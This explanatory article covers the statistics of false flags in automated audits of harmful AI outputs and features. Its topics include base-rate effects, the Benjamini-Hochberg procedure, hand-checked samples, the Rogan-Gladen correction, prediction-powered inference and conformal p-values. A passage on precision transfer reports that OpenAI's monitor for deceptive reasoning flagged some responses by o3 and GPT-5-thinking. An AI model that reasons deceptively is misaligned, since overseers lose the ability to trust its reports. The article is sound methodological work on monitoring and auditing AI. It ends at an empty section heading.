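# Estimating the false discovery rate of automated audits that flag harmful AI outputs or features

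## What an automated audit flags, and what a false discovery rate measures

In an automated audit, software searches for signs of harm in an AI system's outputs or internal workings. Developers and researchers use these audits because a large language model, a program that generates text in response to prompts, can write more in a day than any team could read. Some of the items an audit flags as harmful are not, and the false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, averaged over repeated audits. Statisticians introduced it in 1995 for research that tests many hypotheses at once, and much of its theory comes from statistics and from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Most applications to AI date from 2025 and 2026 and mainly concern ordinary errors or quirks of behaviour, not harms.

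Candidates are the items an audit may flag. A judge, usually another model or a trained classifier, scores each candidate on how harmful it appears, and the audit flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful candidates but also flags more of the harmless ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this trade-off in the company's screening of real conversations, where it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful fraction of the unsafe ones. Other audits create their candidates as they go. *Output Scouting* (2024) considers an auditor who may query a model perhaps 1,000 times and wants to find catastrophic answers, such as a "yes" to the question of whether one can fire an employee for being pregnant.

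### What makes a flag false

An automated audit can flag single outputs, behaviour patterns or internal features. A flag on a single output is false when the output lacks the property the audit looks for. If the property is "encourages the user to stop taking prescribed medicine", a reader can decide whether the output has it by checking the output against the definition.

A behaviour pattern is a claim about how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, for instance that the model gives worse safety advice in French than in English. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such failure modes from failure cases, which are individual bad outputs. It tests each pattern against a null hypothesis, the assumption that the pattern is absent. One such null hypothesis is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100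 words at most 20% of the time. A flag is false when the null hypothesis is true, which can happen even if every example in the audit's report is genuine. Five summaries of over 100 words show that the model sometimes writes summaries that long, but not that it does so more than 20% of the time.

A language model represents text internally as vectors of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those vectors in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An auditor hoping to find where the model represents deception might look for features that become active on deceptive text. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studied an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia-70M. The task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, not to detect harm, and a null feature was one with no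 true association with the label "positive" or "negative". A stricter auditor would require that the feature help cause the model's behaviour. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77% of the features that matched by correlation had no causal effect in a degraded autoencoder, and 9% had none in an excellent one. A flag that is correct about an association may therefore still be wrong about causes.

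A candidate of any kind that lacks the property in question is a true null, whether or not the audit flags it.

### The error rates

Four counts describe the outcome of one audit. Their layout follows *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), which introduced the measure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True nulls | V | U | m₀ |
| Candidates with the property | S | T | m₁ |
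| Total | R | m − R | m |

The auditor sees only m, the number of candidates, and R, the number of flags. All the usual error rates are ratios of numbers in this table:

- Prevalence is m₁/m, the share of all candidates that have the property.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is S/m₁, the share of candidates with the property that the audit flags.
- Specificity is U/m₀, the share of true nulls that it leaves alone.
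- The false positive rate is V/m₀, the share of true nulls that it flags. It equals one minus specificity.
- Precision is S/R, the share of flags that are correct.
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of flags that are wrong, with the value zero if there are no flags.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, its average over repetitions of the audit.

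People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery proportion because both have the same numerator, V, the number of harmless candidates flagged. The false positive rate divides V by the number of harmless candidates, while the false discovery proportion divides it by the number of flags. In a large audit, those denominators can differ by a factor of a hundred.

An auditor can estimate the FDR of a finished list of flags, reporting for example that about 30% are probably wrong. An auditor can also control the FDR by first choosing a limit, say 10%, and then setting the threshold by a rule that keeps the average FDP below it. Neither approach reveals the FDP of the audit at hand, the share of its flags that are wrong, because that would take a correct label for every flag. If nine out of ten audits contain no errors and every flag in the tenth is wrong, the FDR is 10%. Benjamini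 and Hochberg explain why the same limit can't be guaranteed for each single audit. If all candidates are true nulls, one flag is enough to make the FDP 100%, and only an audit that never flags anything could rule that out. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between FDP and FDR for proteomics, and adds that the two are typically close in reasonably large datasets. They are less likely to be close if many errors share a cause, as they would if a judge misread one common phrase in thousands of outputs.

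"Repeated audits" also means audits with the same set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri, an automated auditing agent, extra material: a codebase, or transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. In some cases the codebase reduced how much of the target behaviour Petri drew out, and the transcripts had no convincing benefit. An error rate measured under one set-up may not apply to another.

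### Why most flags can be wrong when the judge is good

Suppose an audit covers 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. There are 1,000 harmful outputs, so it flags 900 of them correctly. There are 999,000 harmless ones, and 1% of those is 9,990. Of the 10,890 flags, 92% are wrong, although the judge's false positive rate is only 1%. The same judge does far better where harm is common, and worse where it is rarer still:

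| Prevalence | Harmful outputs per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |

With π for the prevalence, TPR for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

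and one minus this is the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of all flags. Strictly, that ratio differs from the FDR, which averages the proportion itself, but with thousands of independent candidates the two nearly coincide. A rearrangement shows what drives the result:

false flags per correct flag = ((1 − π)/π) × (FPR/TPR).

The first factor depends on the stream of outputs and the second on the judge. When 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, the first factor is 999. For only 10% of flags to be wrong, a judge that still catches 90% of the harmful outputs would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

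Real prevalences can be that low. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures describe conversations in which harm might occur, and harmful replies should be rarer still if the model usually responds well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as predictive monitors of unethical behaviour, puts the malicious share of user queries at about 8% and computes precision at that prevalence, though it notes that this share is only a proxy for the rate of bad model behaviour. No model in the test had both good precision and few misses. Prevalence also varies by type of harm, which *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates by weighting benchmark results by how often each harm category occurs in real conversations. An audit that pools several categories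 can report a tolerable overall error rate even when most of its flags in the rarest category are wrong.

The 90% sensitivity in the example is generous. At a false positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. With those sensitivities, the share of wrong flags in the example would rise from 92% to 96% and 99%, respectively.

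Two evaluations on topics other than harm report the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check whether citations are genuine, finds that roughly 24 of every 25 flags by GPT-5.1 are false alarms at a prevalence of 2%. The formula above implies that the model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images had a precision of 13% at a prevalence of 1%, while a single detector with a much lower false positive rate had a precision of 57%. This reversed which of the two was better in practice. Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad items hide this effect. On such a set, only about 1% of the flags by the judge in the worked example would be wrong.

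### P-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The worked example took the false positive rate as given. A p-value attaches such a rate to the evidence for each candidate. It is calculated from the data so that, if the candidate is a true null, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. Small p-values are therefore rare among true nulls.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) use shuffling to test whether a language model's mistakes cluster on questions with some property, such as length. They compute the difference in error rate between questions with and without the property, then recompute it for every way of reassigning the property among the questions that keeps the group sizes the same. The p-value is the fraction of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. They study ordinary mistakes,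 but an auditor could test harmful answers in the same way.

A p-value behaves like a false positive rate, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that a flag has a 1% chance of being wrong. That chance also depends on how common the property is among the candidates. False flags also accumulate as an audit tests more candidates. A cutoff of 0.05 applied to all 32,768 features of the Pythia autoencoder would produce around 1,640 flags even if no feature had anything to do with sentiment. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of candidates. This limits the chance of even one false flag but greatly reduces power, the probability that an audit flags a candidate that does have the property. Benjamini and Hochberg argued that in screening, where a second stage will examine the findings, some false leads are acceptable as long as they remain a small share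 of the total.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a limit q for the FDR and sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with its own cutoff, i × q/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Flag the candidate at that rank and every candidate with a smaller p-value.

Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values with q = 0.10:

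| Rank | P-value | Cutoff | At or below cutoff? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.260 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.410 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.630 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank that passes is 4, so the procedure flags the first four candidates. The candidate at rank 3 misses its own cutoff but is also flagged because rank 4 passes. At the same level, Bonferroni would use a cutoff of 0.01 for every candidate and flag two. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.10 would flag five.

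The rule in effect estimates the false discovery proportion at every possible cutoff, then picks the highest cutoff whose estimate is at most q. If all ten candidates were true nulls, an average of 10 × 0.036 = 0.36 of them would fall at or below a cutoff of 0.036. That cutoff flags four candidates, so the estimated proportion of false flags is 0.36/4, or 9%. Raising the cutoff to 0.061 flags five candidates and raises the estimate to 0.61/5, or 12%, which exceeds the limit.

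Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. At a level of 0.05, three findings were significant with the Bonferroni correction. A fourth, lower mortality, was also significant with the new procedure, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the cutoff of 0.0133. They also proved that if the tests are independent, the FDR is at most (m₀/m) × q, where m is the number of hypotheses tested, m₀ is the number of true nulls, and q is the chosen FDR limit. This bound falls further below q as the share of true nulls shrinks.

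The proof covers only the hypotheses that the auditor tests. If the data are a judge's verdicts, the procedure limits errors due to chance in those verdicts but does not correct the judge's misreadings. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that, in its search for changes in behaviour, the validation step controls the FDR but the model that tells behaviours apart remains noisy.

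### Why the strongest of many candidates looks too strong

An observed effect is the sum of a true effect and a chance error. Picking the largest of many observed effects favours candidates whose chance error was positive, so the one picked overstates its true effect on average. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates compared. If every true effect is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 independent results averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2.

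In one analysis, Repantis and colleagues tested 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark on long documents, to see which were associated with errors by Claude Haiku 4.5. On the data used for the search, 20 properties showed a difference in error rate of at least 10 percentage points. Only one stood out from what shuffled labels produced. Questions with a high density of entity phrases had an error rate 36 points lower, but on held-out questions the difference was 5 points. The property's p-value was 0.008, which is low for a single test, but with 34 candidates the expected number reaching that level by chance alone is about 0.28, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure did not flag it. Repantis and colleagues note that the smaller difference is consistent with an exaggerated first estimate but doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

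Audits that rely on a language model's judgement, with no statistical test, can produce many false discoveries. Madras and colleagues estimated FDRs of about 0.4 and higher for several such methods, on harmless questions such as which colours of cat an image model favours.

### Harmless candidates without labels

Each calculation so far has required knowing how true nulls behave. For a pattern in a model's errors, the auditor can learn this by shuffling, which breaks any link between the property and the errors. A single output has nothing similar to shuffle, so the auditor has to know how often the judge gives high scores to harmless outputs. Those outputs are numerous, varied and unlabelled, and a judge that rarely errs on recipes may err often on crime fiction. A modest labelled sample is too small to measure a low error rate. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need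 around 100,000 outputs already known to be harmless to expect ten false flags. One response is to create decoys, which are artificial candidates built to be harmless, and count how many of them the audit would flag.

An output is harmful only relative to a written definition, so even unlimited labelling would not fully settle which flags are false. OpenAI uses detailed guides that describe desired and undesired replies in sensitive conversations, and warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as it refines the guides. Revising a guide can make a correct flag false even if the output stays the same. Applying a definition also takes judgement. Clinicians who rated an OpenAI model's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable agreed in 71–77% of cases.

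## Checking a sample of flags by hand, and correcting for the reviewer's errors

The most direct way to estimate how many flags are wrong is to have people label a random sample of them. This takes far fewer labels than measuring a very low false positive rate. If 15% of the judge's flags are wrong, a sample of 100 should contain about 15 errors.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose reviewers label 200 randomly chosen flags and find that 30 are harmless. The estimated false discovery proportion is 30/200, or 15%. A Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and extreme percentages than the usual "plus or minus" formula, shows how far chance could have moved that figure. For an observed share p in a sample of n, its limits are

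(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the limits are about 11% and 21%. The width depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the number of flags, so 200 labels are about as informative for a million flags as for ten thousand. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many labels.

Expert labels can be slow to collect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of scientific peer review, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, checking 200 flags would take about 32 hours.

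An auditor can often get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by stratified sampling, which means sampling separately from groups with different scores. Suppose an audit has 10,000 flags, of which 8,000 have high scores and 2,000 are just above the threshold. Reviewers label 100 from each group and find 5 false flags among the high scores and 40 among the low ones. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated false discovery rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Pooling the labels without weights would give 45/200, or 22.5%, because low-scoring flags are half the sample but only a fifth of all flags. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, against 2.3 for a simple random sample of 200. If the auditor raised the threshold to drop the 2,000 low-scoring flags, about 5% of the remaining flags would be false.

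The choice of sample can greatly change how often a human reviewer agrees with the automated labels. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), the annotator agreed with the labels on 93 of 100 responses drawn uniformly, but on only 15 of 25 responses drawn from two of the judge's labels and three types of prompt.

An estimate from a hand-checked sample holds only for the threshold, judge and period that produced the flags. Lowering the threshold adds low-scoring flags, which are more often wrong. Changing the judge's prompt changes which outputs it flags. Even with the same threshold and judge, a month with fewer harmful outputs will have a larger share of false flags, because of the base-rate effect in the earlier example of a million outputs.

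### Hand checks in published safety audits

Several safety studies from 2025 and 2026 report enough to calculate the share of checked flags that were false. For *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a way to make audio language models refuse harmful requests, annotators labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Most of the judge's errors were false alarms, in which it flagged safe responses because of their topic. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which studies how a request's time frame and language affect safety, two safety experts checked 270 responses. *RedVox* (2026) tests speech models in several languages. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 300 of its more than 62,000 entries, and a manual inspection covered 50 of the flagged entries. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to flag abusive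 messages from users, not harmful outputs.

| Study | Flags checked | Found false | Share false | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 226 | 43 | 19% | Blinded annotators |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 180 | about 10 | 6% | Two safety experts |
| *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* | 14 | 0 | 0% | One blinded annotator |
| *RedVox* | 50 | 50 | 100% | Unspecified |
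| *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs* | 55 | 46 | 84% | One author, blinded |

The figures range from 0% to 100%, so an auditor can't borrow one from someone else's audit. Some of the samples are also small, and finding no errors in 14 flags is compatible with a true share of errors of up to 22%. The sample in *SARSteer* combines five models with and without the defence, so its 19% doesn't describe the flags on any one model. In *RedVox*, the checked text included the user's request as well as the model's reply, and the request may have triggered the flag.

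The counts for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* are reconstructed from its percentages. The paper reports a precision of 94.4% and a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, but that rate matches 10 errors divided by all 270 responses, not just the harmless ones. Its "false negative rate" of 9.6% likewise matches 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. Dividing the misses by the roughly 196 responses that the experts considered unsafe would give a miss rate of about 13%.

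Other studies report only how often the judge and a person agreed, which doesn't determine the share of false flags. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark for everyday conversations with images, the judge's safety verdict matched the manual one in 269 of 300 cases. If the judge had called 100 of the 300 unsafe, anywhere from 0% to 31% of those flags could be false, depending on how many of the 31 disagreements were among them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports 82% accuracy on 50 safety samples checked by one blinded annotator. It treats the judge's labels as the truth and the person's labels as predictions. This doesn't affect accuracy, but precision calculated this way would be the judge's recall.

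Audits of images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, give less detail about their hand checks. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images and then reviewed "a selection" by hand, but did not report how many it reviewed or how many errors it found. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images. AI Forensics examined 100 by hand and says this confirmed its percentages for revealing clothing. Percentages can match even when individual labels are wrong, because false flags can offset misses.

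Reading flags can also reveal why they are wrong. When GPT-5.5 scored poorly on an evaluation of hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A reviewer who finds such a pattern can correct the judge's instructions, but then needs to check a new sample of flags from the corrected judge.

### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. They may accept a false flag as correct, or they may miss real harm and reject a correct flag. Let φ be the true share of false flags, a the chance that a reviewer rejects a false flag, and b the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct one. The share of flags that reviewers reject will be

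observed share = φa + (1 − φ)b,

and solving for φ gives

φ = (observed share − b) / (a − b).

Suppose 15% of flags are false, and reviewers reject 95% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones. They will then report that about 23% of flags are false. The overestimate comes mostly from correct flags that reviewers wrongly reject, because correct flags far outnumber false ones.

Human reviewers miss some defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. The two agreed on 90% of the conversations, but they would have agreed on 74% by chance because most conversations had no defect. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.90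 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people and an automated grader agreed on 75% of factual claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to have correctly caught more errors than the people had. These were factual errors, not harms, but they show why an auditor shouldn't assume that the person is right when a person and an automated grader disagree. Inspecting only the disagreements, however, can't reveal mistakes that the person and the grader share.

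Some outputs have no clear label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two authors rated 240 responses and discussed every disagreement, but they still classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly harmful. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automated judges disagreed, so ambiguity is probably less common elsewhere. An auditor can report the share of false flags twice, first counting ambiguous flags as false and then counting them as correct. If the two figures are far apart, a larger sample won't help until the definition of harm is clearer.

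Reviewers also need to work without knowing the judge's verdict. If the sample contains only flagged outputs, they will know it anyway, so the auditor has to mix in some outputs that the judge did not flag.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The formula for reviewer error is a version of one that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive on a screening test. An auditor can use their formula to estimate how common harmful outputs are from the share of outputs that a judge flags, without reading the flagged outputs.

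Let f be the share of outputs flagged, π the prevalence, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Flags come from harmful outputs that the judge catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

f = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction,

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1),

which requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, so that the judge does better than chance. The false flags make up (1 − π)(1 − Sp) of all outputs, and dividing by f turns this into a share of flags:

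false discovery proportion ≈ (1 − π)(1 − Sp) / f.

Take an audit that flags 2% of outputs, with a judge whose sensitivity is 80%:

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 25% |
| 99.0% | 1.3% | 49% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% | 75% |

A half-point difference in specificity separates an audit whose flags are mostly right from one whose flags are right about half the time. At 98% specificity, errors on harmless outputs alone would account for all the flags, and below that the corrected prevalence is negative. Sensitivity has almost no effect, because nearly all outputs are harmless and their error rate largely determines the number of false flags. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the middle row would still give 49%.

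Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labelled outputs. Suppose an auditor runs the judge on 1,000 outputs already known to be harmless, and it flags 10. The estimated specificity is 99.0%, which is a false positive rate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.54% to 1.83%. For the audit above, that interval means between 27% and 91% of flags could be false. If the auditor instead labels 200 of the flags and finds 98 false, the 95% interval for the share of false flags is 42% to 56%. Labelling flags is therefore a far more efficient way to estimate how many are wrong. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful for estimating prevalence, or when nobody can read the flags.

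Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected estimate. With n judged outputs, and a calibration set of m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs that people have labelled, its approximate variance is

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

When harm is rare, π² is tiny, so the harmless examples matter most. In the middle row of the table, the best split of a labelling budget would be about 19 harmless examples for each harmful one. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, about ten of each kind, and using it to choose the split.

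They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Intervals based on its raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Even with correction, using a judge may not give a more precise estimate than having people label a random sample. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested improved on human labels alone, given the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did. Both tests concerned the quality of answers, not harm.

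### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It averages a model's predictions over all the data, then corrects that average with a random sample that people have labelled. The auditor doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose a judge gives each of 10,000 flags a probability of being false, and these probabilities average 10%. Reviewers label a random sample of 200 flags and find that 15% are false, while the judge's probabilities for the same 200 average 11%. The judge was 4 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for all the flags is 10% + 4%, or 14%. If the probabilities track the reviewers' labels closely, the confidence interval will be narrower than one from the 200 labels alone. If the judge gives only a yes or no, its verdict is the same for every flag, so it adds no information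 and the estimate is the reviewers' 15%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the predictions count:

estimate = share false in the hand-checked sample + λ × (average prediction over all flags − average prediction in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the 14% above, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

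Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both on human preferences between pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and labels for a tenth of them. The average 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be informative in most cases. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which was between 0.14 and 0.46 for these judges, so it magnified sampling errors by a factor of two to seven. For some combinations of judge and models, the interval around the uncorrected estimate never contained the true value.

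These results are for outcomes much more common than harm. The lowest prevalence in the simulations by Chen and colleagues was 10%. If only 1 in 1,000 of an audit's outputs were harmful, a random sample of 200 would probably contain no harmful ones. The method is more promising for a list of flags, where correct and false flags are usually both common enough for a sample of that size.

### Reusing labels from another audit

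Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of harmful and harmless items from the rest of the data, even when the judge behaves identically on both. For example, if half of a labelled set is harmful because someone collected it to test judges, the judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.0% specificity flags 40.5% of it, which is 9.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 9.5 points to the 2% flagged in the audit and estimate a prevalence of 11.5%, when the true figure is 1.3%. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this error because it uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are measured separately on harmful and harmless outputs. This makes it the safer choice for an old or deliberately balanced set, provided that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

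A judge's error rates may change when it evaluates a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one calibration set for both models, increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true value.

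Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1, for each model, as well as the difference in J between models. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning. But in mathematics, where the same checks looked acceptable, the shared correction still produced a difference of 9 points between models that were almost equal. J is an even weaker safeguard for rare harms. It barely changes across the three rows of the specificity table (0.795, 0.790 and 0.785), although the share of flags that are false rises from 25% to 75%, so an auditor of rare harms needs to look at specificity itself.

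Precision transfers even less well than specificity because it also depends on prevalence. AEI, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning has a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses by the model o3 and 2.1% of those by GPT-5-thinking. If the 81% applies to o3, the monitor's false positive rate is just under 1%. If that rate and the recall stayed the same for GPT-5-thinking, about 45% of the flags on the newer model would be false, compared with 19% for o3. Each new model needs its own sample of flags because the monitor's precision falls when deceptive reasoning is rarer.

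### A judge that flags nothing

The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had an automated gate meant to catch failures. The gate flagged nothing in 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Most of the problems reviewers found were ordinary, such as wrong items in a customer's cart, though a few involved allergens or out-of-stock products.

When f = 0, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen correction is Sp − 1, which is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. The corrected prevalence therefore can't be above zero, however many defects there are. Checking flags by hand doesn't help either, because there are none to check. The false discovery proportion is then zero by convention, which is the best possible score, even if the gate missed many defects.

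The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes led to a flag because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Reviewers can discover such a fault only by reading unflagged outputs, which again takes a great many labels when harm is rare. If they read 300 random unflagged outputs and find no harm, up to about 1% of such outputs could still be harmful, or as many as about 10,000 missed cases in an audit of a million outputs.

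## Estimating the rate from harmless reference examples, or without any

An auditor who checks flags by hand has to label a new sample whenever the judge or the threshold changes. A reference set of real outputs that people have already found harmless can be reused, because the auditor only has to run the new judge on it. The auditor can also use it to choose a threshold before anyone has read a flag.

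### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares a candidate's score with the scores of n harmless references:

p = (1 + number of references that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose an output scores 87, and 4 of 999 references score 87 or more. Its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

This p-value is valid if a harmless output and the references are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. The harmless output is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It gets a p-value of 0.005 or less only if it lands in the top five, which has probability 5/1,000. Ties can only make the p-value larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the output itself. Without it, an output that outscored every reference would have a p-value of zero, even though a harmless output could score that high.

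By this argument, the p-values stay valid even if the judge is poor, though the audit will miss harmful outputs that the judge ranks among harmless ones. The auditor needs to settle on the judge and its prompt before scoring the references, and can't train the judge on those references.

To control the FDR, the auditor applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the conformal p-values. These aren't independent, because every candidate is compared with the same references. If those references happen to score low, all the p-values are too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that the procedure tolerates this kind of dependence and keeps the FDR within the same bound as for independent tests. The dependence does invalidate other standard methods, such as Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains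 any outliers. With large samples and three times as many candidates as references, a nominal 5% test using Fisher's method would raise a false alarm on 20.5% of clean batches.

### The guarantee for one reference set

The bound on the FDR holds on average over both reference sets and candidates, so it describes many auditors who each collect their own references. A real auditor usually reuses one set, and if that set is unrepresentative by chance, it can give too many false flags in every audit.

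How much the false positive rate varies between reference sets depends on their size. For n references and a p-value cutoff of α, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 references and a cutoff of 0.01, the rate averages 1%, but the middle 95% of reference sets give rates from about 0.5% to 1.7%. At a cutoff of 0.001, where an output has to outscore every reference, one set in twenty gives a rate at least three times the nominal 0.1%. The relative error is largest at the low cutoffs that an audit for rare harms needs.

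Bates and colleagues therefore raise each p-value enough that, for a chosen share of possible reference sets, such as 90%, all the adjusted p-values are valid given the particular set used. With 1,000 reference examples, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, about 0.001, to 0.0046. They compared ordinary and adjusted p-values on standard outlier-detection data, none of it produced by AI. Outliers made up a tenth of each test set, and the FDR target was 20%.

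| Data | FDR exceeded by a tenth of reference sets: ordinary | Adjusted | Power: ordinary | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 23% | 20% | 68% | 61% |
| Mammography | 29% | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | 27% | 17% | 42% | 10% |
| Shuttle | 23% | 20% | 98% | 98% |

Averaged over reference sets, the FDR with ordinary p-values was about 20% or below in all four cases. The adjustment sacrifices almost no power where outliers are easy to spot, but most of it where they are hard to spot. An auditor who will use one reference set for a year has more reason to accept that loss than one who collects new references for every audit.

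### How many references a rare harm requires

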